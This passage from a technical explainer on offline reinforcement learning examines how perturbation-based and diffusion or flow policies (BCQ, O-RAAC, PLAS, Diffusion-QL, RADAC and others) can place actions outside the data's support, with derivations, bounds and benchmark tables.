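UDAC (*Uncertainty-aware Distributional Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) keeps the same formula but replaces the VAE with a diffusion model, which generates an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Chen, Wang and colleagues made this change because, they argue, a VAE handles data from several different controllers poorly. They used the same values of $\lambda$ as O-RAAC and reported the same best range. Fukazawa and colleagues call this design ORAAC-Diffusion and tuned its $\lambda$ for each task in their D4RL comparisons, trying 0.1, 0.2, 0.4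 and 0.6.

### How far does an adjustment go?

For a small adjustment $\zeta$, the critic is roughly linear around the anchor:

$$Q(s, b+\zeta) \approx Q(s,b) + g\cdot\zeta$$

where $g$ is the critic's gradient with respect to the action. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of $\zeta$, the best adjustment is $\Phi\, g/\|g\|$. This has length $\Phi$ however small the gradient is. Under a squared-error penalty, by contrast, the policy moves in proportion to the slope, so a slight error moves it slightly. A radius gives better protection against large errors and worse protection against small ones.

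In practice, adjustments may be smaller than the limit. The networks in BCQ and O-RAAC end in a tanh function, which approaches its maximum without reaching it, and the critic's value estimate may be highest somewhere inside the allowed region.

In the walking-robot example, the logged torques ranged from −0.3 to 0.3 and were all worth about 50, while the critic assigned a value of 80 to the unrecorded torque of 0.9. If the imitator reproduces the recorded range and $\Phi = 0.05$, the largest torque available is 0.35. If the critic's value rises linearly from 50 at 0.3 to 80 at 0.9, it is 52.5 at 0.35, so one update can add an error of at most 2.5 instead of 30. But BCQ also uses adjusted actions in the critic's training target. If an error of 2.5 occurred in every state, the errors could build up to $2.5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or about 250 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

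Fukazawa and colleagues describe the limit as a Euclidean length, $\|\zeta\| \le \Phi$, but BCQ and O-RAAC limit each coordinate separately, so the allowed adjustments form a cube instead of a ball. In $d$ dimensions, each corner of the cube is $\Phi\sqrt{d}$ from the imitated action. With a limit of $\lambda = 0.25$, that distance is 0.43 for Hopper's three motors and 0.61 for the six motors of HalfCheetah or Walker2d. With $\lambda = 0.5$ on HalfCheetah, it is 1.22.

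The corners are not rare extremes, either. The adjustment that maximises a linear critic under a per-coordinate limit is

$$\zeta = \Phi\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(g_1), \dots, \operatorname{sign}(g_d)\big)$$

which is always a corner unless some component of the gradient is exactly zero.

### The safety margin

When is an adjusted action certain to stay inside? Let $\mathcal{S}_G(s)$ be the imitator's support in state $s$, and let $m(b)$, the anchor's margin, be the distance from $b$ to the nearest point outside it. Fukazawa and colleagues give the condition

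$$m(b) > \Phi \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b + \zeta \in \mathcal{S}_G(s) \ \text{ for every } \|\zeta\| \le \Phi$$

Every point outside the support is at least $m(b)$ away, and the adjustment moves the action at most $\Phi$, so the action stays inside the support when $m(b) > \Phi$. If $\Phi$ instead limits each coordinate separately, the general condition must be the stricter $m(b) > \Phi\sqrt{d}$.

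The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an anchor near the edge of the support stays inside if its adjustment points inwards. A small margin means only that some permitted adjustment would leave the support.

Thin supports make small margins common. Suppose the anchors are spread evenly over a cube with sides of 1, which is half the permitted range in each dimension. For this shape, a margin of $\Phi$ is enough even with per-coordinate limits. The share of anchors with a large enough margin is $(1-2\Phi)^d$:

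| $\Phi$ | One motor | Three motors | Six motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

With $\Phi = 0.25$, an imitated action is safe from being pushed off the data only if the supported region around it is more than 0.5 wide in every dimension. Most controllers are too precise to produce regions that wide. If a controller has no randomness, any nonzero perturbation moves the action off the data.

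Holes in the support have a similar effect. If the support is a ring, an anchor can be well inside the outer edge but close to the inner one. A gap between two modes also adds edges, but a policy can leave the data by crossing an edge even if there is only one mode.

BCQ has a partial safeguard against pushing actions off the data. Its VAE turns a random input into an action, and BCQ clips each coordinate of that input to between −0.5 and 0.5. This favours typical actions over extreme ones, so the imitated actions probably start further from the edge of the data.

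### Value gradients that point off the data

An edge matters only if training pushes anchors across it. The adjustment network is trained to increase the value or CVaR, and its objective has no term for keeping actions on the data. Fukazawa and colleagues point out that the critic's gradient can be perpendicular to the surface on which the recorded actions lie, and the adjustment then moves the action straight off that surface.

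If the critic's errors averaged zero, its gradient would point out of the data's support at some edges and into it at others. But BCQ then picks the candidate with the highest estimated value, which favours off-support actions that the critic overestimates. Suppose each of its ten candidates independently has a 5% chance of being off the support, and the critic overestimates such candidates enough that one is chosen whenever any are present. The chosen action is then off the support with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

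Armengol Urpí and colleagues saw a related effect on Hopper's expert data. They compared O-RAAC with a risk-neutral version, which they describe as equivalent to BCQ with a distributional critic. Under the original controller, the robot often leaned too far one way. The risk-neutral policy corrected this but made the robot lean dangerously far the other way, where they say there was too little data for good estimates. O-RAAC kept the robot within the safe range. Leaning is a property of the state, so this is not direct evidence of unsupported actions, but the mechanism is similar because following the critic's slope took the policy to states where the critic was unreliable.

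### What does Lemma 4.1 prove?

Fukazawa and colleagues formalise the argument in a lemma. Fix a state, let $O$ be everything outside the imitator's support, and suppose that:

- some anchor $b^*$ has a region $A$ of positive volume $|A|$ that lies within $\Phi$ of it and inside $O$
- the policy's density satisfies $p(a \mid s) \ge c > 0$ everywhere in $A$.

Then the leakage $\delta$, the policy's probability of acting in $O$, satisfies

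$$\delta \ge c\,|A| > 0$$

The proof takes one line. Since $A$ is part of $O$,

$$\delta = \int_O p(a \mid s)\,da \ \ge\ \int_A p(a \mid s)\,da \ \ge\ c\,|A|$$

They add that further training of the adjustment cannot bring the leakage to zero as long as the density in $A$ stays above $c$.

The lemma is correct, but its second assumption, that the policy acts in an unsupported region with positive probability, is nearly the same as its conclusion, that the policy has positive leakage. The proof never uses the anchor or the radius, so the same statement holds for a Gaussian policy trained by behaviour cloning, or any other policy with positive density in some unsupported region. The lemma also doesn't establish how large the leakage is. With $c = 0.01$ and $|A| = 0.001$, it guarantees only one action in 100,000. Fukazawa and colleagues themselves call it "a conditional mechanism statement".

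The important question is whether training really sends probability into $A$. Consider again the cube with sides of 1, and suppose that the critic's value rises steadily in every coordinate. Every anchor then moves by $\Phi$ in each coordinate, the whole cube shifts, and the leakage is

$$\delta = 1 - (1-\Phi)^d$$

With six motors, this is 26% for $\Phi = 0.05$ and 82% for $\Phi = 0.25$.

The adjustment network could avoid this by learning to make smaller adjustments near an edge, since it receives the anchor as an input. But it would learn this only if the critic's value fell beyond the edge, where the critic has no data. The value might still fall there, by luck or because of how the critic generalises. The lemma's assumption is therefore plausible for a thin support, but an experiment is needed to confirm it.

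The lemma is also limited because $O$ is the outside of the *imitator's* support, not the data's. If a poor imitator fills the gap between two modes, a policy that always acts in that gap has no leakage by this definition, and an anchor in the middle of it may have a large safety margin. If the imitator gives every action positive density, as one with unbounded Gaussian output noise does, $O$ is empty and the lemma is uninformative.

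### The ring and the centre

The ring-and-centre dataset is simple enough that we can calculate the effect of each perturbation radius. We again cut each mode off at two standard deviations, so the ring lies between 0.82 and 0.98 from the origin and the central cluster lies within 0.20 of it. We assume for now that the imitator reproduces both exactly and that the limit on the perturbation is Euclidean.

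With $\Phi = 0.05$, a ring anchor can cross an edge if it is between 0.82 and 0.87 or between 0.93 and 0.98, and about 43% of ring anchors are. With $\Phi = 0.1$, every ring anchor can cross, because the ring is only 0.16 wide and no anchor is more than 0.08 from an edge. Fewer anchors in the central cluster can cross its edge, about 22% at $\Phi = 0.05$ and 54% at $\Phi = 0.1$.

Because the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the result depends on direction. With $\Phi = 0.05$, about 43% of ring anchors near the horizontal and vertical axes can still cross. The share rises to about 81% near the diagonals, where changing both coordinates by the full limit can move the action directly inwards or outwards.

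Which way would training push them? For a risk-averse method, the answer is probably inwards. CVaR at level 0.1 is about −11 on the ring and 4.5 in the centre. A critic that is right about both, and that interpolates smoothly between them, slopes towards the centre all the way across the gap. It therefore moves ring anchors inwards by the full radius:

| $\Phi$ | Ring anchors that leave the ring | Distance from the origin afterwards |
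|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21% | 0.77–0.93 |
| 0.1 | 70% | 0.72–0.88 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.57–0.73 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.32–0.48 |

None of the anchors reaches the centre, because the gap is 0.62 wide. The adjustment moves them only part of the way to the safe actions and leaves them in the gap. This can happen even if the critic is right about every recorded action.

An action at the ring's inner edge needs an adjustment of at least 0.31 to reach the middle of the gap. Small radii therefore let actions move only slightly past the ring's edges, and only large ones let them fill the gap. If each coordinate is limited separately, the threshold falls to about 0.22 along the diagonals, so O-RAAC's usual 0.25 would be enough for roughly one in six of the ring anchors there.

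In the experiment by Fukazawa and colleagues, O-RAAC and its diffusion and flow versions all placed many actions between the ring and the centre. With $\lambda$ set to zero, each version reduced to its imitator. As $\lambda$ grew, modes split or actions spread into the gap, and at larger values the policy could jump to corners of the square, far from any data. They conclude that the failure is structural rather than a result of poor tuning, and that even small adjustments can systematically produce OOD actions.

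The calculation supports a narrower version of this claim. Small adjustments do push actions past the edge of the data, but at $\Phi = 0.05$ they push them at most 0.05 past it. A density threshold might count such an action as OOD, while a distance rule with a radius of 0.1 would usually accept it. Actions fill the gap in the plots only if $\Phi$ is large or the imitator is poor.

In the VAE version, at least some of the actions in the gap come from the imitator. When Fukazawa and colleagues trained a VAE on these data by behaviour cloning alone, with no critic or adjustment, it already put actions there, so setting $\lambda$ to zero cannot remove them. Their diffusion model reproduced both the ring and the centre closely, which makes the diffusion version a better test of the adjustment itself. That version also filled the gap.

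A single-anchor policy also cannot change how often it starts from each mode. About 80% of O-RAAC's anchors come from the ring, whatever the critic has learned about it. BCQ's choice among ten candidates would help if it ranked them by CVaR. The chance that at least one of ten anchors comes from the centre is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, and in that case the policy could choose that anchor without crossing the gap.

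### Leaving the data on purpose

Zhou and colleagues argue that leaving the support can be useful if the user controls it. In their method, PLAS, the policy chooses the VAE's input instead of sampling it at random, with each coordinate limited to between −2 and 2 by default. The policy can therefore pick the best action the VAE can produce, with no need to adjust it afterward. An optional layer changes each coordinate of the action by up to $\Phi$, specifically to let the policy go beyond the data.

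They expect this to help when the dataset is poor or lacks variety, and when rewards and transitions change smoothly with the action, so that the critic generalises well. For instance, if all the recorded torques are slightly too weak, a slightly stronger one may well be better, and the critic's slope may be good evidence of this even though the dataset contains no torque that strong.

Zhou and colleagues tested five sizes on data from random and half-trained policies. The table gives normalised D4RL scores:

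| $\Phi$ | Hopper medium | Walker2d medium | HalfCheetah medium | Hopper random | Walker2d random | HalfCheetah random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 39.3 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 25.8 |
| 0.05 | 35.5 | 64.8 | 41.3 | 11.1 | 6.8 | 25.7 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 | 66.9 | 42.2 | 11.6 | 2.4 | 27.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 62.1 | 42.2 | 12.2 | 1.3 | 27.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 39.2 | 40.4 | 13.3 | −0.3 | 28.3 |

On the medium data, small adjustments helped on all three robots. The best size was 0.05 for Hopper and about 0.1 for the other two, and the largest size always did worse than the best. The drop was clearest on Hopper, whose score halved between 0.05 and 0.1 and at 0.2 was little better than that of a robot acting at random.

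Results on the random datasets are weaker evidence that perturbed actions leave the data. Random actions probably cover much of the permitted range, so even an action adjusted by 0.5 may be close to one in the log. The gains on Hopper and HalfCheetah are also small, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the Walker2d runs were unstable.

Zhou and colleagues found that the extra layer usually did not help on the mixed datasets, medium-expert and medium-replay. With the best size chosen for each dataset, the layer raised the score on Hopper's medium-replay data from 27.9 to 51.9 but lowered it on Walker2d's from 30.2 to 14.3. These scores are averages over three seeds, and choosing the size by test score favours the version with the layer.

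A radius that works for one method is hard to transfer to another. On Hopper's medium data, PLAS collapsed at $\Phi = 0.2$, whereas O-RAAC used 0.25 and kept the robot upright for 499 of 500 steps on average. The two differ in how they choose the anchor, in their critics and in the rewards. Armengol Urpí and colleagues also evaluated O-RAAC at the checkpoint with the best CVaR, which could hide a later collapse. Neither experiment measured how many actions left the support, so the scores show which radii worked but not whether the policy left the data at those radii.

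### Can an adjustment reach another mode?

Ghanem and Ghogho (2026) criticise adjustments for the opposite reason in *Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They want the policy to reach good actions outside the data and argue that local adjustments cannot move it far enough.

They start from a method called Q-learning with adjoint matching, which trains a flow policy (one that turns noise into an action by following a learned velocity field) towards

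$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\tau\big)$$

where $\tau$ here is a temperature. If $\beta$ gives an action zero density, so does $\pi$, however high its value. Some versions therefore add a learned Gaussian "edit" to the flow's output. Ghanem and Ghogho object that this only works if the flow has already produced something close to a good action. Where there are no data, it hasn't, and a local edit cannot cross the gap to a distant mode unless its variance is large enough to destabilise the policy.

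In the ring example, adding zero-mean Gaussian noise to an anchor at 0.9 will practically never move it into the central cluster if the standard deviation is 0.1 in each direction. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it will land there less than 1% of the time, and most samples will be in neither mode. A learned edit can also shift its mean, so one with no size limit could jump straight to the centre. The objection is therefore strongest against edits that have to stay small, and their small size is also what makes them safe.

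Their alternative changes the flow's training data. A helper policy $\pi_\omega$ learns to pick actions that the critic rates highly, and these replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the recorded ones:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\beta(a \mid s) + \varepsilon\,\pi_\omega(a \mid s)$$

The flow can now move probability directly to a distant region. However, if the helper's actions are unsupported, a perfect copy of $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ has a leakage of $\varepsilon$ before the critic influences it further. The critic's errors can then multiply this leakage, as with a reverse KL penalty. If the leakage starts at 10%, a critic that overrates those actions by $3\tau$ would raise it to 69%. This calculation leaves out that Ghanem and Ghogho's full method also flattens the mixture's density. Despite the risk of leakage, they report results competitive with or better than earlier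 methods on control tasks with sparse rewards, so the critic's errors on those tasks were evidently not severe enough to cancel the benefit.

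## Do diffusion and flow policies avoid the gaps in the data?

A generative policy uses a neural network to turn random noise into an action. Unlike a single Gaussian, its action distribution can have several peaks, so it can reproduce two modes and leave little probability in the gap between them. But if the network is continuous, some probability always remains in the gap. Training the policy to maximize a critic's value estimates can also move its actions outside the range of the data.

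### Three ways to turn noise into an action

In the earlier example, the state's recorded actions cluster around −1 and 1, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1. About 0.1% of the actions fall in the gap between −0.7 and 0.7.

A conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The encoder turns a recorded action and its state into a distribution $q$ over codes $z$, and the decoder $f(z,s)$ turns a code back into an action. Training minimises

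$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|f(z,s)-a\|^2\big] + w_z\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid a,s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\big]$$

To act, the policy draws a code $z$ from a standard normal distribution and decodes it into an action. The first term of the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards codes that look like draws from that distribution, so the two terms conflict. Where the codes of two modes overlap, the decoder with the lowest squared error outputs an average of the actions that could have produced the code.

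For instance, suppose the encoder gives the two modes Gaussian codes centred on $-m$ and $m$, each with variance $1-m^2$. If we ignore the spread within each mode, the best decoder is $\tanh\big(mz/(1-m^2)\big)$:

| $m$ | KL term | Probability in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 15% |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 1.4% |

Emptying the gap requires well-separated codes, which the KL term penalises.

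A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes each recorded action with standard normal noise $\epsilon$,

$$a_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ increases. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ then learns to predict the noise by minimising $\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(a_t,t,s)\|^2$. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it in steps.

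The best prediction is again based on an average, this time over all the recorded actions that could have produced $a_t$. When the noise is heavy, that average is in the gap. However, the policy takes only a small step towards it before predicting again with less noise, and by the last steps usually only one mode is plausible.

A flow model joins a noise draw $z$ to a recorded action $a$ by a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)z + ta$, and learns the velocity along it by minimising

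$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|v_\theta(x_t,t,s) - (a-z)\|^2\big]$$

To act, it starts at $z$ and follows the learned velocity from $t=0$ to $t=1$. At $t=0$ the noise says nothing about which action it will be paired with, so the best velocity points at the mean of the data. A single full-length step would land in the middle of the gap every time. For our two modes we can write down the best velocity exactly and follow it in equal steps:

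| Steps | Probability in the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.8% |

Even with a perfectly trained network, sampling in ten steps puts several times as much probability in the gap as there is in the data. Fukazawa and colleagues use ten steps in their flow policy.

### A continuous map has to cross the gap

More steps do not solve the problem completely. A VAE decoder, a flow and a diffusion model with deterministic steps each map noise to actions. Suppose the map is continuous, and one noise value leads to the mode at −1 and another to the mode at 1. As the noise moves from the first value to the second, the action passes through every value between −1 and 1, so some noise must lead into the gap.

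How much noise depends on the slope of the map. If the action changes by at most $L$ per unit of noise, crossing a gap of width $w$ uses a stretch of noise at least $w/L$ long. With equally likely modes, the crossing falls in the middle of the normal distribution, where its density is about 0.4:

$$P(\text{gap}) \gtrsim 0.4\,\frac{w}{L}$$

Our gap is 1.4 wide, so a map with a slope of at most 10 sends about 5.6% of the noise into it. With a slope of at most 100, the share falls to about 0.6%. To match the data exactly, the map would need a slope of about $5 \times 10^{20}$ at the gap's midpoint, because the data's density there is about $8 \times 10^{-22}$.

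By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, adding dimensions of noise does not reduce the share of actions that land in the gap. That share can be smaller when the modes are unequal. If one mode has only 5% of the actions, the crossing between modes can sit in the tail of the noise, and the share at a slope of 10 falls to about 1.4%.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, extend the argument to many modes. Suppose $N$ modes, at least $\Delta$ apart, each receive more than a share $\tau$ of the probability. Then the probability $B$ outside all the modes satisfies

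$$B \ge \frac{(N-1)\,\Delta}{2L}\,h(\tau)$$

where $h(\tau)$ is the height of the standard normal density at its $\tau$ quantile. With 16 modes, $\Delta = 1.4$, $L = 10$ and $\tau = 0.01$, at least 2.8% of the probability is wasted between modes. For two equal modes this bound is only half as strong as the direct calculation.

They also prove a limit on the number of modes, but it is much less useful. At $\tau = 0.01$, the limit is about $1 + 545L/\Delta$. At most 99 modes can each hold more than 1% of the probability anyway, so the limit is informative only when $L/\Delta$ is below about 0.18. The lowest ratio they measured was 1.67.

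### Random steps and discrete choices

The proofs by Datres and colleagues cover deterministic samplers, but many diffusion models add fresh noise after each step. The same starting noise can then end in either mode, so no fixed region of the starting noise leads to the gap.

The argument still holds if we treat the starting noise and all the later draws as one long noise vector. The final action is a continuous function of this vector, so some values of the vector lead into the gap, and the same bound applies with $L$ as the slope with respect to the whole vector. Random steps can help by making that slope steeper, or by moving an action out of the gap before the last step.

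*Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a diffusion model has positive density everywhere because its reverse steps add fresh Gaussian noise. The zero-density rule would therefore place no action outside the support of a diffusion policy trained by imitation.

The argument does not apply to a policy that makes a discrete choice. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of Gaussians, which picks a component at random and then draws an action from it. No continuous path joins the components, so only their tails reach into the gap. BCQ's choice among ten candidate actions is also discontinuous, though it favours actions whose values are overestimated.

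### Imitating the ring and the centre

Fukazawa and colleagues trained a VAE, a diffusion model and a flow model on the ring-and-centre dataset by imitation alone. The VAE put actions in the gap, and the diffusion model reproduced both modes most faithfully. The flow model produced a sharp ring but gave the centre too little probability, and its edges spread slightly outwards.

The diffusion result can be consistent with the continuity argument because a continuous map may put very few actions in the gap. The gap is about 0.62 wide and the centre holds 20% of the data, so a map with a slope of 10 would put at least 1.7% of its actions in the gap, and one with a slope of 100 at least 0.17%. Fukazawa and colleagues plotted 1,000 actions for each trained policy in their main comparison. At 0.17%, only about two of those points would fall in the gap, and they would be easy to miss.

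The flow model's blurred edges fit a result from image generation. *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data* (2025) perturbed what diffusion models had learned about a set of small photographs, and the samples looked no different. The flow models it tested were all less robust. This is weak evidence about robot actions, because they have only a handful of dimensions, while images have thousands.

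### Diffusion models that interpolate between modes

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow Gaussians centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They drew 100 million samples from the model, enough to show that some fell between neighbouring modes, where there was no training data.

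They traced the problem to the score, the gradient of the log-density, which sets the direction in which the sampler moves. Between two modes the true score switches direction abruptly, especially in the final, least noisy steps. The network learned a smoother version, so samples near the midpoint did not move away fast enough. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) accepts this explanation and proposes using the score's higher derivatives to sharpen it between modes.

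In a grid of 25 two-dimensional clusters, stray samples fell only between nearest neighbouring clusters. More training data and more sampling steps both reduced the number of stray samples. Aithal and colleagues used 1,000 steps, whereas the diffusion policy of Fukazawa and colleagues uses five by default, so results from image models may be too optimistic for robot policies.

Moving the third mode from 3 to 4 made samples between it and its neighbour much rarer. This is consistent with the continuity argument, because the share of samples that land in the gap depends on $w/L$ and can fall as the gap widens if the slope $L$ grows faster than the width $w$. The reason may be that when modes are far apart, samples settle on one of them earlier, while the noise is still heavy and the score is smooth enough to learn accurately. That leaves more steps to separate the two groups. If so, the most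 troublesome gaps are narrow ones with sharp edges.

Aithal and colleagues also found a way to detect stray samples. In the last steps of sampling, the model's estimate of the finished sample keeps changing if the sample is stray and otherwise settles. Filtering on this variation removed over 95% of the stray samples in their synthetic datasets and kept 96% of the good ones. A policy could in principle use the same test to reject an action and draw another.

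### Sixteen routes past the obstacles

Datres and colleagues tested imitation on four navigation tasks with known modes. In each, the policy sees one picture of the obstacles and outputs a complete path of 60 points. The table gives the share of paths that reached a goal without a collision:

| Task | Valid routes | Plain regression | VAE | Diffusion | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 0% | 96% | 100% | 94% |
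| Sequential | 4 | 0% | 94% | 89% | 91% |
| Corridor | 16 | 0% | 47% | 41% | 44% |
| Radial | 16 | 0% | 48% | 44% | 49% |

Regression averaged the routes and always failed. The generative policies found at least 94% of the routes in every task, but more than half of their paths failed when there were 16 routes.

Datres and colleagues looked for crossings by taking pairs of noise values that led to different valid routes and testing points along the straight line between them. For the diffusion and flow policies, almost none of these points gave invalid paths in the two easier tasks, but about half did in the 16-route tasks. The measured slope, relative to the distance between routes, was also much lower in the 16-route tasks, at 1.7 to 3.5 compared with 7.7 to 20.6 in the easier ones.

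The theory predicts this pattern but accounts for only part of the failures. With 16 modes and a ratio of 2.6, the bound implies that at least 8% of the probability falls between modes, far less than the observed failure rate. The measured slope is a lower estimate. A path that follows the right corridor but clips an obstacle also counts as a failure.

The VAE failed when the KL term had too much weight. On the two-route task, its success rate fell from 97% to 17% as the weight rose from 0.01 to 0.31, and it was zero from 0.62 upwards. With four routes, a weight of only 0.04 reduced it to zero. The codes no longer contained any information about the route, so the decoder could only average the routes. Datres and colleagues note that ACT, a well-known imitation method for robots, uses a default weight of 10.

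How much this matters depends on whether the data have several modes. Datres and colleagues estimated that five popular simulated robot benchmarks average between 1.0 and 1.2 modes per state, and regression was competitive on all five. The benchmarks did not include D4RL's locomotion tasks, but the result supports the suspicion that states with two real modes are rare in such data.

In a clearer test, a real surgical robot had to grasp tissue on either side of a sensitive area, and the 90 demonstrations were split evenly between the sides. The regression policy aimed between them and failed all 20 trials. One autoencoder policy learned to grasp on only one side and still succeeded 85% of the time, so a policy can avoid the gap without representing both modes.

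### Diffusion-QL: the critic's gradient through every step

*Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced Diffusion-QL, which adds a critic's value to the denoising loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta) - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

The algorithm generates an action from noise, computes the critic's gradient at that action, and passes the gradient back through every denoising step. It doesn't tie the action to a reference action or limit how far it can move, so only the denoising loss keeps the action near the data.

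The denoising loss averages over recorded actions, as forward KL does, and has a similar weakness. In the nearly noise-free steps, the network trains only on inputs close to recorded actions, so the loss hardly constrains its output elsewhere. If the critic overrates an action far from the recorded ones, the value term can shift probability toward it while barely raising the denoising loss.

On the ring-and-centre data, Fukazawa and colleagues found that Diffusion-QL drifted towards highly rated, sparsely covered pockets on the ring. With a small $\eta$ it went back to imitating both modes, and with a larger one it concentrated on the ring. A VAE trained with the same kind of objective filled the gap between the ring and the centre with actions.

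The ring has the higher average reward, so a critic that predicts average return should rate it higher. This preference is a failure to avoid risk, which Fukazawa and colleagues describe as a structural failure of risk-neutral methods. Only the drift towards sparse pockets is relevant to whether the policy stays in the data.

### Flow Q-Learning and its one-step policy

Passing gradients back through many steps is slow and can be unstable. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) avoids it by training two policies. As *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method, a flow model learns only to imitate the data, and a second network, the one that acts, turns noise into an action in a single step. Let $b(s,z)$ be the flow's action for noise $z$. The one-step policy $\mu$ minimises

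$$\mathbb{E}\big[-Q(s,\mu(s,z)) + w\,\|\mu(s,z) - b(s,z)\|^2\big]$$

Copying the flow's output in this way is called distillation. The penalty resembles TD3+BC's, except that each noise draw has its own target. Half of these targets are near −1 and half near 1, so the penalty does not pull the policy towards their mean.

If the critic's value has a constant slope $g$, the best one-step policy is

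$$\mu(s,z) = b(s,z) + \frac{g}{2w}$$

This is an imitated action plus an adjustment, much as in the anchor methods, but with a penalty instead of a fixed radius. Our supported region extends 0.3 either side of the centre of a mode, so an action at the centre leaves the region once $g$ exceeds $0.6w$. Moving to the other mode incurs a penalty of $4w$, so the policy is more likely to shift both modes a little than to abandon the worse one. On the ring-and-centre data, Flow Q-Learning often kept both modes and did not remove probability from the ring.

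The distillation penalty limits the Wasserstein distance between the two policies, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *ReFORM* proves that no positive limit on this distance can keep a policy inside the support, unless the support is the entire action space. Moving 1% of the probability from the mode at 1 to the middle of the gap adds at most 0.01 to the squared distance, and moving less probability adds proportionally less, so a small enough amount can move into the gap under any positive limit.

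A one-step policy also has to cross the gap in a single pass through the network. A flow can build up a steep jump over several steps, because their slopes multiply. At the midpoint of our ten-step example, the last three steps stretch distances by factors of about 3, 8 and 28. If the one-step network cannot reproduce such a steep jump, training with squared error pushes its outputs towards values in between, which lie in the gap. Distillation could therefore bring back some of the averaging that the flow removed.

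The same concern applies to newer one-step policies that skip distillation. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (Nguyen, 2025) and *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) both train a network to predict the average velocity over the whole path from noise to action. A single step with an ordinary flow would land on the mean, and using the average velocity avoids this. But noise values on opposite sides of the boundary between modes need very different average velocities, so the network still has to learn an abrupt change at that boundary.

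### RADAC: imitation applied to the acting policy

RADAC (risk-aware diffusion actor-critic) is the method that Fukazawa and colleagues propose. It keeps the structure of Diffusion-QL but replaces average return with CVaR:

$$L_\pi(\theta) = L_{BC}(\theta) - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(Z(s,a))\big]$$

$L_{BC}$ is the denoising loss and $Z(s,a)$ is the predicted distribution of returns. In O-RAAC and UDAC, the imitation loss trains only the model that supplies the anchor. RADAC has a single network, so the imitation loss trains the policy that acts.

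The critic predicts 32 quantiles of the return by default. In the loss for the 5th percentile, an overestimate counts 19 times as much as an underestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction down to a value that returns fall below only 5% of the time. The critic's training target uses an action drawn from the current policy in the next state. Like TD3, RADAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target.

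CVaR at level 0.1 is then the mean of the lowest three quantiles, at about 1.6%, 4.7% and 7.8%. This estimate is coarse because the penalty on the ring applies 5% of the time, so two of the three quantiles fall among the penalised outcomes. Even a perfect critic would estimate the ring's CVaR at about −18 instead of −11. The centre still correctly looks much better than the ring.

In the ring-and-centre experiment, RADAC began by imitating both modes, and after about 200 rounds of training it still put much of its probability on the ring. Between 400 and 800 rounds the critic learned about the penalties and the ring thinned. By 950 most of the actions were in the centre. Raising $\eta$ in separate runs had a similar effect. Fukazawa and colleagues report that the gap did not fill in either case, as it did with the diffusion version of O-RAAC.

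The KL bound does not explain this success, because abandoning the ring, which holds 80% of the data, makes the forward KL too large for the bound to be useful.

A more likely explanation is that the early denoising steps largely determine which mode an action will join, and the later ones pull it towards nearby recorded actions. CVaR's gradient can change the mode in the early steps while the imitation loss keeps the later steps accurate, so actions can switch modes without ending up in the gap between them. O-RAAC adjusts the action after the last denoising step, so no later step can pull it back towards the data. Fukazawa and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and even if none of 1,000 samples fell in the gap, about 0.3% of the policy's actions could still land there.

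## How often do trained policies choose unsupported actions?

Fukazawa and colleagues trained eight policies on the ring-and-centre data. One of them, RAFMAC, is RADAC with a flow model in place of the diffusion model. The table shows where most of each policy's actions ended up:

| Policy | Trained to raise | Where its actions went |
|---|---|---|
| VAE with a value term | Average return | The gap |
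| Diffusion-QL | Average return | The ring, including sparse patches of it |
| Flow Q-Learning | Average return | Often both modes, sometimes mainly the ring |
| O-RAAC with a VAE, diffusion or flow anchor | CVaR | The gap |
| RADAC | CVaR | The centre |
| RAFMAC | CVaR | The centre and a thinner ring |

Only the VAE and the O-RAAC family have a serious problem with unsupported actions here. For Diffusion-QL and RADAC, increasing the critic's weight mostly moved probability from one mode to the other.

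Fukazawa and colleagues suggest that RAFMAC keeps some of the ring because a flow moves probability smoothly and tends to preserve its shape, while the random steps of a diffusion model let actions cross the gap. They saw the same overall pattern with a second random seed.

### Penalties for speed and leaning

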